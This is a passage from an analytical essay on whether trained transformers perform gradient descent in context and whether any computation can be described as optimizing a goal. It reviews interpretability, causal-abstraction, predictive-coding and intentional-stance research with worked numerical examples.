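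The fourth account leaves out the steps. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a limited set of linear rules, which they reused throughout training. This allows two sensible ways to predict. A memorizing predictor averages over the rules in the set, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. A generalizing predictor allows for any rule from the distribution the set was drawn from, which again means ridge regression. Suppose the set contains only y = x and y = 2x, and the noise has a variance of 1. On our prompt, the memorizing predictor gives about 4.87, and the generalizing predictor gives 4 if the slopes also have a variance of 1.

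The researchers modeled the transformer's output as a weighted mixture of these two predictions. Each predictor's share depends on how well it does on the training data and how complex it is, which they estimated by compressing its code and data. With three fitted numbers and no access to the network's weights, the model explained an average of 97% of the variation in the network's regression predictions across many settings. It also accounts for why, at intermediate sizes of the stock, networks first generalize and then switch to memorizing with more training.

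This account predicts the network's outputs very well, but it does not show how the network computes them. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on the kind of sequences the network had seen in training, and they call extending it to other sequences an important next step. They wanted to explain why a network learns one strategy and not another, so their account is compatible with many mechanisms. The memorizing phase also fits premise 1 poorly, because a network in that phase averages over rules it has already seen, and its prediction need not come from the line that minimizes the squared error on the prompt.

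Some of this evidence does come from inside the networks. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to read the counterparts of the 8 (the sum of input times target) and the 1.6 (the least-squares slope) in our example. The 8 became readable around the seventh layer and the slope around the twelfth, which is the right order. Probes for the 8 did much worse on networks trained with a single fixed rule, where nothing had to be learned from the prompt. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use the sum of input times target, so finding it does not show which of them a network implements. The probes also had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas a linear probe could read these quantities in the researchers' own constructions. As with the earlier probes, these results don't show whether later layers use the quantities. To find out, we would have to change something in the network.

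### Swapping states between runs

The simplest way to change a system is to remove a part. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) describes how Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known time-series forecasting systems. The much smaller systems that remained forecast as well as before or better, so the accuracy of the full systems was not evidence that the language model did the forecasting.

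Removing a part shows whether it matters, but not what it represents. To find out what it represents, researchers swap states between runs, as with the 11 above. They call this an interchange intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm works out whether the objects in the first pair are the same, does the same for the second pair, and then compares these two intermediate results.

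Suppose a network has learned the task, and we suspect that certain activations encode whether the second pair matches. We run it on circle, circle, star, square, and it outputs "no" because only the first pair matches. We then run it on four triangles and copy the suspected activations from this run into the first. Under the algorithm, the second pair now counts as matching, so the output should change to "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

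Causal abstraction turns this into a definition. It requires a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, such that

translation of (the network's run after a change) = the algorithm's run after the translated change

for every change that the translation covers. The algorithm then gives a simplified but accurate account of what causes what in the network.

The translation is necessary because networks rarely store each variable in its own set of units. In an earlier study of a network trained on the task with the pairs, researchers found no set of units that corresponded to an intermediate result. They found the result after rotating the activations, which means describing them with weighted sums of units instead of single units. For example, if two units hold a and b, one variable might be a + b and another a − b.

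The hand-written layers for gradient descent need a translation too. After the first layer, our prompt has become (1, 1.2), (2, 1.4) and a placeholder of −2.4 at the query, 3. The current slope, 0.8, isn't stored directly, but we can recover it by dividing the placeholder by the query and flipping the sign. A different prompt, (1, 1) and (2, 1), would have a slope of 0.3 at this point. To swap in that slope, we have to change the targets to 1.7 and 2.4, the errors of a line with slope 0.3 on our original examples, and the placeholder to −0.9. After the second layer, the prediction is 2.85. Gradient descent gives the same prediction when it continues on our examples from a slope of 0.3, so the construction passes the test.

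### Any network and any algorithm

If translations are necessary, it matters which ones we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if we allow all of them, we can match any network to any algorithm for the task. Its translations reversibly redescribe each layer's activations, so we can swap part of the new description and convert the result back into activations.

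The theorem makes five assumptions, which the researchers consider mild. It assumes that one could in principle list the possible inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that in every layer some activations lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

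The adding programs show how such a match is possible. Suppose someone claims that the formula program is really the loop. Copying the loop's total of 11 into a run with n = 4 should give 14, but the formula program's only intermediate number is 20. A translation can stipulate that, in this run, a total of 11 corresponds to 28. When we replace 20 with 28, the program halves it and returns 14. But to arrive at 28, we had to add the loop's remaining terms ourselves. When activations identify the input, an unrestricted translation can do this in general, by computing what the algorithm would output and choosing activations that lead to it.

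Such translations can be built in practice, and the researchers trained some using reversible neural networks. In one experiment, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person to whom Kristi gives something. A language model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. In a model with 410 million weights, a powerful enough translation gave nearly perfect swaps at every stage of training, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The swaps were perfect even in untrained models with random weights. These models could not do the task at all, so the translation must have supplied the ability to do it.

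On the task with the pairs, learned translations failed to match an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, probably because they were not powerful enough. They also failed on the language task when the test used different names from those used to train the translation. Sutter and colleagues see this as a sign that generalization should play a crucial part in such analyses.

### What could justify a restriction

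Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which blocks the theorem. In the language experiment, the success of linear translations also rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would want. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this into a principled argument for linearity. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Not every network stores its variables linearly, either. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that record the position of a symbol in the magnitude of its activations. A rule that allowed only linear translations would miss such a variable.

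Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, since we can use the translation to control the network. But they think not every such implementation explains much. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what the system will do on inputs we have not tried, or after further training. If a child uses the obvious algorithm to solve the task with the pairs, we can expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces. A contrived translation supports no such expectation, because nothing in it determines how the network will handle arrows. On this view, a restriction is justified if the translations it permits help us predict new behavior, and the right restriction may differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

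They point to some evidence that linear translations can do this. Huang and colleagues found that causal variables located with linear translations helped predict whether a model would still be right on variants of a task. In one example, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variant changes the currency.

This seems the right standard for premise 1, since people attribute goals in order to predict behavior. But under this standard, mathematics alone cannot justify any restriction in advance. A claim that a trained transformer runs gradient descent inside should state which translations it allows. The same search for a translation should fail on an untrained network and do worse when the target is Newton's method. The translation should also work on prompts not used to find it, such as ones with larger inputs or more examples. Even then, success would justify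 predictions only about further regression prompts, not about what the network does with other kinds of input.

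## Equivalence claims that held only under idealized assumptions

The closest matches between networks and gradient descent come from small models trained on regression problems or sequences of numbers. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed something much bolder, that a GPT model trained on ordinary text implicitly finetunes itself when it learns from examples in its prompt. Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task, which changes its weights. Later tests support only much weaker versions of this claim.

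### Attention rewritten as a weight update

The argument uses the same identity as the hand-written attention layer. After one step of gradient descent from weights W₀, a linear layer's output for an input q is

W₀q + sum of eᵢ(xᵢq),

where xᵢ is the input of training example i. The error signal eᵢ is the slope of the loss at the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. Dai and colleagues then take an attention layer, drop the softmax, and separate the examples in the prompt from the text of the query. The layer's output is then

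W₀q + sum of vᵢ(kᵢq).

Here W₀q is the layer's output without any examples, and vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key at position i in the examples. Because the two expressions have the same form, Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and treat the sum as an update to W₀.

However, vᵢ need not come from a loss, as eᵢ does. Suppose a layer with random weights happens to produce the keys 1 and 2 and the values 5 and −1. In the rewritten form, the examples have "updated" the layer by 5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 3, although the layer has learned nothing. This equivalence by rewriting holds whatever the weights are. We could invent a loss that produces the update, −vᵢwkᵢ for each position, but we could do that for the random layer too. The hand-written construction for regression supports a stronger claim, because its values contain a particular line's errors on the data in the prompt.

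The case for implicit finetuning therefore rests on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text-classification datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic. They ran each model with no examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and with no examples in the prompt after finetuning on those same examples. They then compared the changes made by prompting and finetuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

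| Measure (average over six datasets) | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's corrections that prompting also made | 86% | 89% | none |
| Cosine between changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention weights on the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before finetuning |
| Agreement in how attention ranks the examples (1 is perfect) | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

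The overlap in corrections is less impressive than it looks because prompting worked far better than finetuning. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. A method that gets 92.7% of answers right will repeat most of finetuning's corrections whatever its mechanism, and the overlap was 91.8%. On the harder SST5, the overlap was 67%, although prompting got only 45% right overall. That is more overlap than we would expect from accuracy alone, but some questions may be easy to correct by any method.

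Dai and colleagues also designed a new attention layer by analogy with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries part of the earlier steps into each new one. The layer raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%, which they take as support for their account. But the new term also gives more weight to recent positions, and they mention earlier work that had already found this helpful in language models.

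### Weak baselines

Random changes are a weak baseline for these similarity scores. A random change usually makes a model worse, while prompting and finetuning both made these models better. Two changes that improve a model at the same task may well resemble each other more than either resembles a random change, even if different mechanisms produced them. A cosine of 0.2 is well above chance in thousands of dimensions, but it is far from a match, since it corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees and 90 would mean no relation.

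Dai and colleagues also say that in-context learning and finetuning both perform gradient descent, use the same examples in the same order, and act on the attention keys and values. The first similarity just restates the rewriting of attention as gradient descent. The others follow from the setup, because the researchers let finetuning change only the key and value tables and gave it one step per example, in the order of the prompt. These restrictions make the comparison fairer, but the similarities they produce can't count as evidence that the two processes are alike.

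Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a further problem in the score for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, let z be the original output, with length 1. Suppose that prompting adds r and finetuning adds r′, where r and r′ have length √3 and are at right angles to z and to each other. The new outputs, z + r and z + r′, both have length 2. After rescaling, they differ from z by (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Both differences contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4, even though r and r′ are unrelated. That is higher than either average in the table. If r and r′ had length 1, the cosine would still be about 0.15. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, leaving out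 the rescaling reduced the average score from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues then ran the comparison on models with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. Across five datasets, the corrected score for attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model, so this measure gives no evidence about in-context learning. For changes in attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, and the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets. Pretraining may have slightly increased the similarity on this second measure.

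The network's structure also gives reason to doubt the claim. In a forward pass, a layer's output depends only on earlier layers. The gradient for that layer's weights also depends on later layers, because they determine how a change in the layer affects the final prediction. Prompting can't reproduce this dependence on later layers, so Deutch and colleagues tried a variant called layer-causal gradient descent. It converts each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction and adjusts the layer to improve that prediction, without using any later layer.

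This variant resembled prompting more closely. The average cosine rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. The similarity between the attention weights themselves fell from 0.435 to 0.283, but Deutch and colleagues consider that measure unreliable because the weights from before any change can dominate it. They describe the new scores as still low and note that all these measures assume a match in every layer, so a looser correspondence remains possible.

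### Any pretrained model, or some choice of weights

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses that the literature had often conflated. The universal hypothesis is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in any pretrained transformer, for any well-defined task. The existence hypothesis is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make the two equivalent. They attribute the universal hypothesis to Dai and colleagues, while the hand-written constructions support only the existence hypothesis.

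Experiments on networks trained for regression don't close this gap, because internet text isn't laid out as input-output pairs followed by a query. But a single counterexample would refute the universal hypothesis, which Shen and colleagues concede may be too strong. Even if that hypothesis is false, some language models might still use gradient descent on some tasks.

Shen and colleagues checked whether real weights resemble the constructed ones by examining LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. In the construction, the query and key tables keep the input and discard the target, so they have ones on part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. LLaMA-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers. If the input and target each took up that many, the query and key tables would have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 ones, so more than 99.99% of their entries would be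 zero. The value table would be about 75% zeros. Shen and colleagues found that a much smaller share of the entries in LLaMA-7B's tables was close to zero.

This is evidence against the construction as written, but not against every layer that does the same job. A table that keeps the first of two numbers and drops the second has the entries 1, 0, 0 and 0. If a network rotates the two numbers by 45 degrees before storing them, the equivalent table has four entries of size ½ and no zeros. Networks often store variables in rotated form, as with the intermediate results in the task with pairs of objects. The share of zeros therefore depends on how a network arranges its activations.

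Shen and colleagues also examined GPT-J, another language model, at several points between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. Its weights kept changing, but its ability to learn from a prompt stayed about the same. This shows that many settings of the weights can implement the same in-context learning algorithm.

Their remaining objection is that the constructed layer divides by the number of examples, which varies from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. Linear attention has this problem with prompt length, but softmax attention does not.

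### The order of the examples

If two procedures are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Ordinary gradient descent averages the loss over all examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models, however, are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is probably not gradient descent.

They measured the difference by giving LLaMA-7B the same eight labeled news articles in ten different orders. The model's next-token probabilities varied much more with the order when the articles were in the prompt than when the researchers finetuned the model on them. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

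The argument about averaged losses is weaker than it looks, because gradient methods that process one example at a time also depend on the order of the examples. On our prompt, taking one gradient step per example gives a prediction of 2.16, as with DeltaNet, and swapping the examples changes it to 2.22. Dai and colleagues finetuned one example at a time, so the argument does not apply to their version of the claim.

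Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and also tested stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch, and Adam, a popular variant that adjusts its step sizes. Both were less sensitive to order than prompting was. But training ran for 200 passes through the examples, with measurements every 20, and sensitivity to order faded as it went on. Dai and colleagues made a single pass, where order should matter more, so we can't infer from this experiment how sensitive their procedure would have been.

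Even the hand-written layers become sensitive to order if each position can use only itself and earlier positions, as in a model that generates text. After the first layer, the first example's target then contains the error of a line fitted to that example alone. Two such layers predict 3.78 for our prompt, or 3.84 if the examples are swapped, whereas two full steps of gradient descent predict 3.6. Strictly speaking, this is no longer gradient descent. But if we require exact gradient descent, we can rule out stacks of such layers in every text-generating model without testing one, so it is more useful to ask how closely a model approximates the algorithm.

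### Different answers from the same examples

Directly comparing outputs gives better evidence against the universal hypothesis. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as finetuning data, and compared the ten most likely next tokens under the two methods. They finetuned the whole model in some runs and only the value matrix of one middle or late layer in others, because the inner model that gradient descent supposedly adjusts might be a small part of the network.

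The lists of likely tokens from prompting and finetuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. This held for every form of finetuning tested, though the search could not cover every part of the network that might contain an inner model. Finetuned versions with different learning rates and training lengths also usually had little overlap with each other. We should therefore expect low overlap between two somewhat different runs of gradient descent, so low overlap can't rule out every form of the algorithm.

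The difference in efficiency is harder to dismiss. On the news dataset, finetuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Across the datasets, Shen and colleagues found that finetuning needed far more examples than prompting to reach comparable accuracy. They suggest that a prompted model may use the examples to identify the task and then rely on what it learned in pretraining. A model trained on many news articles can already distinguish sports from business, so the examples only need to indicate which labels to use.

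This possibility matters for premise 1. In the regression experiments, L is the error of a candidate rule on the examples in the prompt. If a language model only has to recognize a familiar task, it may not need to lower any such error, so there may be no L to attribute to it.

### When training leads to a gradient step

Even for one linear layer, the data determine whether training on next-element prediction produces the gradient-based optimizer that von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized. Zheng and colleagues give a broader condition that covers the case already mentioned, in which the numbers in the first element are independent and average zero. It requires that a product of several of these numbers average zero whenever at least one of them appears in it only once. This keeps the weights that would mix different numbers at zero throughout training.

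They also calculated how well the resulting optimizer works. In their sequences, a hidden rule multiplies each number by a factor of size 1 at every step, so the numbers never grow or shrink. Take sequences with one number per element, starting at a. A gradient step from zero, with learning rate c and the loss averaged over the sequence so far, predicts ca² times the correct next number. The squared error over all training sequences is smallest at

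c = (average of a⁴) / (average of a⁶),

which is 3/15 = 1/5 when a comes from a standard normal distribution. A sequence that starts at 1 then gets a prediction one fifth of the right size. One that starts at 2 gets four fifths, and one that starts at 3 gets nearly twice the right value.

The average is one fifth, and a longer sequence doesn't help, because the error comes from the step size. Zheng and colleagues proved the same average for elements with several numbers, provided the training sequences are long. The layer predicts perfectly only in special cases, for example when the first element of each sequence has a single nonzero number that is always the same size.

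Zheng and colleagues also studied a case that breaks their condition, in which every sequence starts with a list of ones. They proved that training then does not lead to a plain gradient step unless the researchers force the mixing weights to stay at zero. In simulations without this constraint, the layer seemed to learn something closer to preconditioned gradient descent. The internal representations of words might not meet the condition either.

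### Bringing the softmax back

Much of this theory applies to attention without the softmax. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extended it to softmax attention and to classification. In the paper's task, each prompt contains 100 labeled points on a sphere, divided among five classes that are new in each prompt, and a single attention layer predicts the class of another point. The loss is cross-entropy, as in language models, and is large when the model assigns little probability to the right answer.

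Dragutinović and colleagues proved that a softmax attention layer with suitable weights performs a step of kernel gradient descent. A kernel measures the similarity of two points, and kernel gradient descent fits a linear model to transformed inputs whose dot products equal these similarities. The kernel here falls off exponentially with the squared distance between the points. If the query and key both have length 1, their squared distance is 2 minus twice their dot product, so the kernel is the exponential of that dot product, up to scaling. The softmax computes this exponential before dividing by the total. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a learning rate that adapts to the context.

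Calling the adaptive rate a "learning rate" stretches the term, because this rate changes with the query's position among the examples. Ordinary gradient descent produces one updated model and applies it to any query, so its rate does not depend on the query. Before the final conversion to probabilities, the layer's output is a similarity-weighted average of the labels, multiplied by a constant, which kernel smoothing describes just as well as gradient descent does.

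The proof also requires the step to start from zero. All classes then begin with equal probability, so the error on each example is its label minus the same constant. Because the final conversion to probabilities ignores that constant, the layer can use the labels themselves. After a first step, the errors would differ between examples, and a second layer would have to compute them.

In the experiments, the trained layers mostly matched the theory, and two numbers, the kernel width and the learning rate, were enough to describe them. Some layers instead learned to attend to the most distant points and rule out their classes. The extension covers one layer on artificial data, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave networks with several layers as an open problem.

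The dispute about language models is therefore unresolved. Shen and colleagues called the equivalence an open hypothesis in 2024, and *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists gradient descent as one of several explanations of in-context learning. The experiments on pretrained models are strong evidence against the idea that prompting a model amounts to finetuning it. They don't rule out the narrower claim that some layers run something like gradient descent on some prompts, but supporting that claim would require evidence from inside a pretrained model.

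### Predictive coding and backpropagation

A similar dispute in neuroscience has a clearer outcome. Neural networks usually learn with backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates the slope of the loss for every weight by working backward through the layers from the error at the output. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this directly, because the change in one connection would depend on activity in distant layers. Predictive coding, a theory of the brain, seems to avoid this problem. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts its activities to reduce the prediction errors. It then changes each connection using only nearby activity and errors.

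Whittington and Bogacz discovered that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, reports that the two produce identical weight changes under certain conditions. A research paper, *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), has a less guarded title. Rosenbaum examined the role of those conditions in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2021).

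Predictive coding and backpropagation can produce different weight changes even in a chain with one hidden unit. Suppose the input is 1, both weights are 1, and the target is 3. In a forward pass, the hidden unit and the output are both 1, so the output is 2 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, backpropagation changes each weight by 2, before any learning rate is applied. Predictive coding instead fixes the output at 3 and finds the hidden activity v that minimizes ½(v − 1)² + ½(3 − v)². This gives v = 2, which leaves an error of 1 at each connection. The first weight then changes by 1 × 1 = 1, half as much as under backpropagation, and the second changes by 1 × 2 = 2.

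To obtain a match, researchers add the fixed prediction assumption, under which the network keeps using the predictions from its original forward pass while it adjusts its activities. In the example, the output error stays at 2, the hidden error settles at 2, and both weights change by 2.

Rosenbaum proved that this version of predictive coding gives the exact gradients if the activities start at their forward-pass values, the step size for adjusting them is 1, and the number of adjustments is at least the number of layers. With these settings, each hidden error changes only once, in order from the last layer to the first, according to the backpropagation formula. The equivalence holds because the added assumptions turn predictive coding into backpropagation, plus operations that compute only zeros.

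Without the fixed prediction assumption, predictive coding is a different algorithm from backpropagation, though it can still learn. Rosenbaum found that it reached about the same accuracy as backpropagation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, although its weight changes did not match the gradients. Training took 31 seconds instead of 8. On a larger network for classifying photographs, the loss kept growing. Similar accuracy on the digits would have been poor evidence that the two algorithms were the same.

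Researchers originally wanted to find a form of backpropagation that a brain could plausibly run. Rosenbaum notes that the usual formal derivations of predictive coding do not produce the fixed prediction assumption. Any neural machinery that could run predictive coding with this assumption and a step size of 1 could also run backpropagation directly, so it is doubtful that the modified version is any more plausible than backpropagation.

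## Why almost any computation can be described as optimizing something

Dai and colleagues rewrote attention as a weight update, and their rewriting works for random weights as well as trained ones. This is one case of a wider problem for premise 1. For almost any computation, a mathematician can find some L that it optimizes, often by defining L in terms of the computation itself. According to the triviality objection, describing a system as optimizing something is uninformative if every system can be described that way.

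If premise 1 is true of everything for some L, then premises 2 and 3 imply that everything has a goal, even a doorbell. To keep the argument, we therefore have to restrict which L's count. Several exact results show how much this restriction has to exclude.

### The sequence 1, 5, 2

In a transformer, an attention layer usually passes its output to an ordinary layer, which multiplies it by a table of weights W. Let A(x) be the attention output for a query x without any context, and A(C, x) the output when a context C comes first. The ordinary layer then computes W × A(C, x). But it would compute exactly the same thing without the context if somebody had replaced W by a new table that satisfies

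new W × A(x) = W × A(C, x).

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that such a table exists whenever A(x) is not zero, and they worked out the smallest change that produces it:

change in W = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

This change has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, A(x). It does not change the layer's response to any input at right angles to A(x). The result extends to stacks of layers with shortcuts and layer normalization if some constants added in each layer change too. In a 10-layer transformer, the outputs with the context and the outputs with the changed weights agreed to about a millionth. This checks the arithmetic, since the two must agree whatever the network has learned.

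If the context arrives one token at a time, each token produces a new W, and Dherin and colleagues proved that this sequence of weights is a form of gradient descent, with a loss that changes at every step. Suppose all the quantities are single numbers, with W and A(x) both equal to 1. If the first token raises the attention output to 5 and the second lowers it to 2, the implied weights are 1, 5 and 2.

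Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves a number W from 1 to 5 if the loss is −4W, because the slope is −4 everywhere and the update gives 1 − (−4) = 5. The loss 3W then moves W from 5 to 2, because its slope is 3 and 5 − 3 = 2. Any sequence of numbers or tables can be produced this way. If the next change is G and the learning rate is h, the loss −GW/h produces it.

The numbers 1, 5, 2 could have been drawn at random. We had to know each next number before we could write down its loss. The first loss favors large weights and the second favors small ones, and neither has a minimum. If the next number is 17, the loss −15W gives that step.

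Dherin and colleagues make this point themselves. They note that the gradient-descent form follows from algebra for any sequence of updates, and that the theorem holds for any prompt, for untrained weights, and for recurrent networks as well as attention. They consider their result informative because the loss at each step has a specific meaning. Its slope measures how much the new token changed the attention output, and is zero when the token changes nothing. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, the changing losses also add up to the squared error on the examples in the prompt, and the whole process becomes one ordinary step of gradient descent. This is an existence proof, like the hand-written layer of 2022.

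Their experiments compared the implied weight changes in a transformer pretrained on linear regression with real changes made by finetuning the ordinary layers on the same examples. The error on new queries fell in a similar way under both, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. As in the earlier regression tests, similar errors are weak evidence of a shared method. The similar directions are better evidence, because the algebra doesn't require them. A comparison with an untrained network, like the one Deutch and colleagues made for Dai's measures, would show how much of the similarity comes from training.

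The implied change also depends on the query, unlike finetuning, and this matters for calling it learning. For another query, the same first token might raise the attention output from 1 to 3, and the implied weight would be 3 instead of 5. Finetuning produces a single set of weights that is used for all queries. Dherin and colleagues accept that in general no single weight change represents a context exactly, and they fit an approximate one to a sample of queries. In a one-layer network trained on regression, the approximation worked well on new queries once the sample was large enough. Unlike the theorem, this result is empirical and could have turned out otherwise.

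### A goal for every deterministic policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some goal in some environment. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same output after the same history of inputs and outputs. The goal is fixed, unlike a loss that changes at every step.

They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would behave after any sequence of inputs and wants to interpret it as pursuing a goal. The theorist couples the system to an imaginary environment, which receives the system's actions, returns sensor values, and produces a success signal that the system cannot observe. The system counts as optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. On this interpretation, the imaginary environment represents both what the system wants and what it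 believes, which may be wildly false.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), describes how to construct an environment for a doorbell that rings when somebody presses the button and is otherwise silent. At every step, the environment picks a sensor value at random (pressed or not pressed) and signals success with probability 3/4. If the doorbell ever rings without a press or stays silent after one, the environment permanently enters a state the paper calls "doom", in which it never signals success.

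The real doorbell never triggers doom. Its chance of not having succeeded after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A doorbell that first misbehaves at the third step has only three chances to succeed, and it misses all three with probability 1/64. One that misbehaves only after a rare pattern of presses is less likely to fail, but it still can, because the random sensor values make every pattern possible. So every other policy does worse. The success probability at each step has to be less than 1, because if success were guaranteed at some step, nothing the doorbell did afterwards would matter, and other policies would tie with it.

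A policy that involves chance cannot be uniquely optimal in this sense. A system that flips a coin is a mixture of deterministic systems, and its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. Such a policy can still tie for optimal, for example in an environment where no action makes a difference. It can be the unique optimum if we compare only systems with limited memory.

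McGregor and colleagues say the theorem is, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". If an agent is anything that behaves optimally for some goal and some beliefs, no special behavior distinguishes agents from other systems. A language model with random weights that always prints its most likely token is deterministic, so by the theorem it has a goal too.

They do not conclude that doorbells are agents. They suspect that attributing to a real system the belief that it must act exactly as it does will rarely, if ever, help to explain it. They write that their framework lacks a way to rank the attributions. In Dennett's account of the intentional stance, treating a system as rational is far more productive for some systems than for others, and the theorem does not capture this difference. They suspect the solution lies in limits on memory and computation. The framework also leaves out how a system represents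 its beliefs. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of that number is 49, but the framework treats these as the same belief.

The construction also doesn't help predict new behavior, because we need to know the complete policy to define the test environment. If we have seen the doorbell only during the day, we can define one environment in which success requires it to ring at night and another in which success requires it to stay silent at night, and both fit everything we have seen.

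One could try to tighten the test by also examining the machine's internal states. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) require that each internal state correspond to a set of beliefs, that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and that the outputs be optimal given those beliefs and a reward. (A POMDP is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty about the state of the world.) These requirements limit what anyone can attribute to the machine, but the hidden world and the reward exist only in the interpretation, and neither has to match anything outside the machine. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing a hidden world. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for the earlier version of this test, which covered beliefs but not goals, as relatively weak in formal terms.

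### Rewards inside language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the theorem about unique optima does not apply to them. But a partly random policy can be the unique optimum if the definition of success is changed slightly to include a bonus for spreading probability across choices or a penalty for departing from some reference behavior.

Developers use an objective of this kind when they train a finished language model further with reinforcement learning. A reward R gives each response a score, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from the original, which serves as the reference. As Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, recount, the best possible model under this objective is

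p(response) = p_ref(response) × exp(R(response)) / total,

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula also works backwards. For any two models that give every response some probability, the reward

R(response) = log (p(response) / p_ref(response))

makes p the optimum. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and a second model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The rewards are log 1.6 = 0.47 and log 0.4 = −0.92. We get the same rewards whether the second model comes from careful training or from somebody altering its weights at random until the probabilities happened to be 0.8 and 0.2.

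Rafailov and colleagues used this identity in direct preference optimization, which they introduced in 2023. Developers had previously trained a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trained the language model to produce responses that scored highly. Direct preference optimization replaces the reward with the logarithm above, times a constant, and adjusts the language model directly so that the response people preferred gets the higher value. Under a standard model of how people choose, this has the same optimum as the older method. The resulting "implicit reward" is informative because people's choices shaped it, whereas the formula alone would yield a reward for any model. The implicit reward is not evidence of planning, because it scores finished responses and the proof does not depend on how the network produces them.

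*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that ordinary next-token training already puts a reward, which it calls the endogenous reward, into a language model. The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward from the behavior of an expert at earning it. In one version, the task is to find a score for each possible token that best explains the expert's choices. The paper shows with a line of algebra that this version has the same objective as language model training. A language model's logits, the scores it computes before turning them into probabilities, therefore solve the problem.

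For a complete response, the reward that they extract is

reward = α × log p(response) + a constant that depends only on the prompt,

where α is a positive scale factor. The endogenous reward thus ranks responses to a prompt by how likely the model is to write them. Any model that assigns probabilities has such a reward, including an untrained one. A related paper illustrates how much depends on the version of the problem. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive an objective that consists of the usual likelihood plus a second term, which links the scores at successive steps. Ordinary next-token training has no such term.

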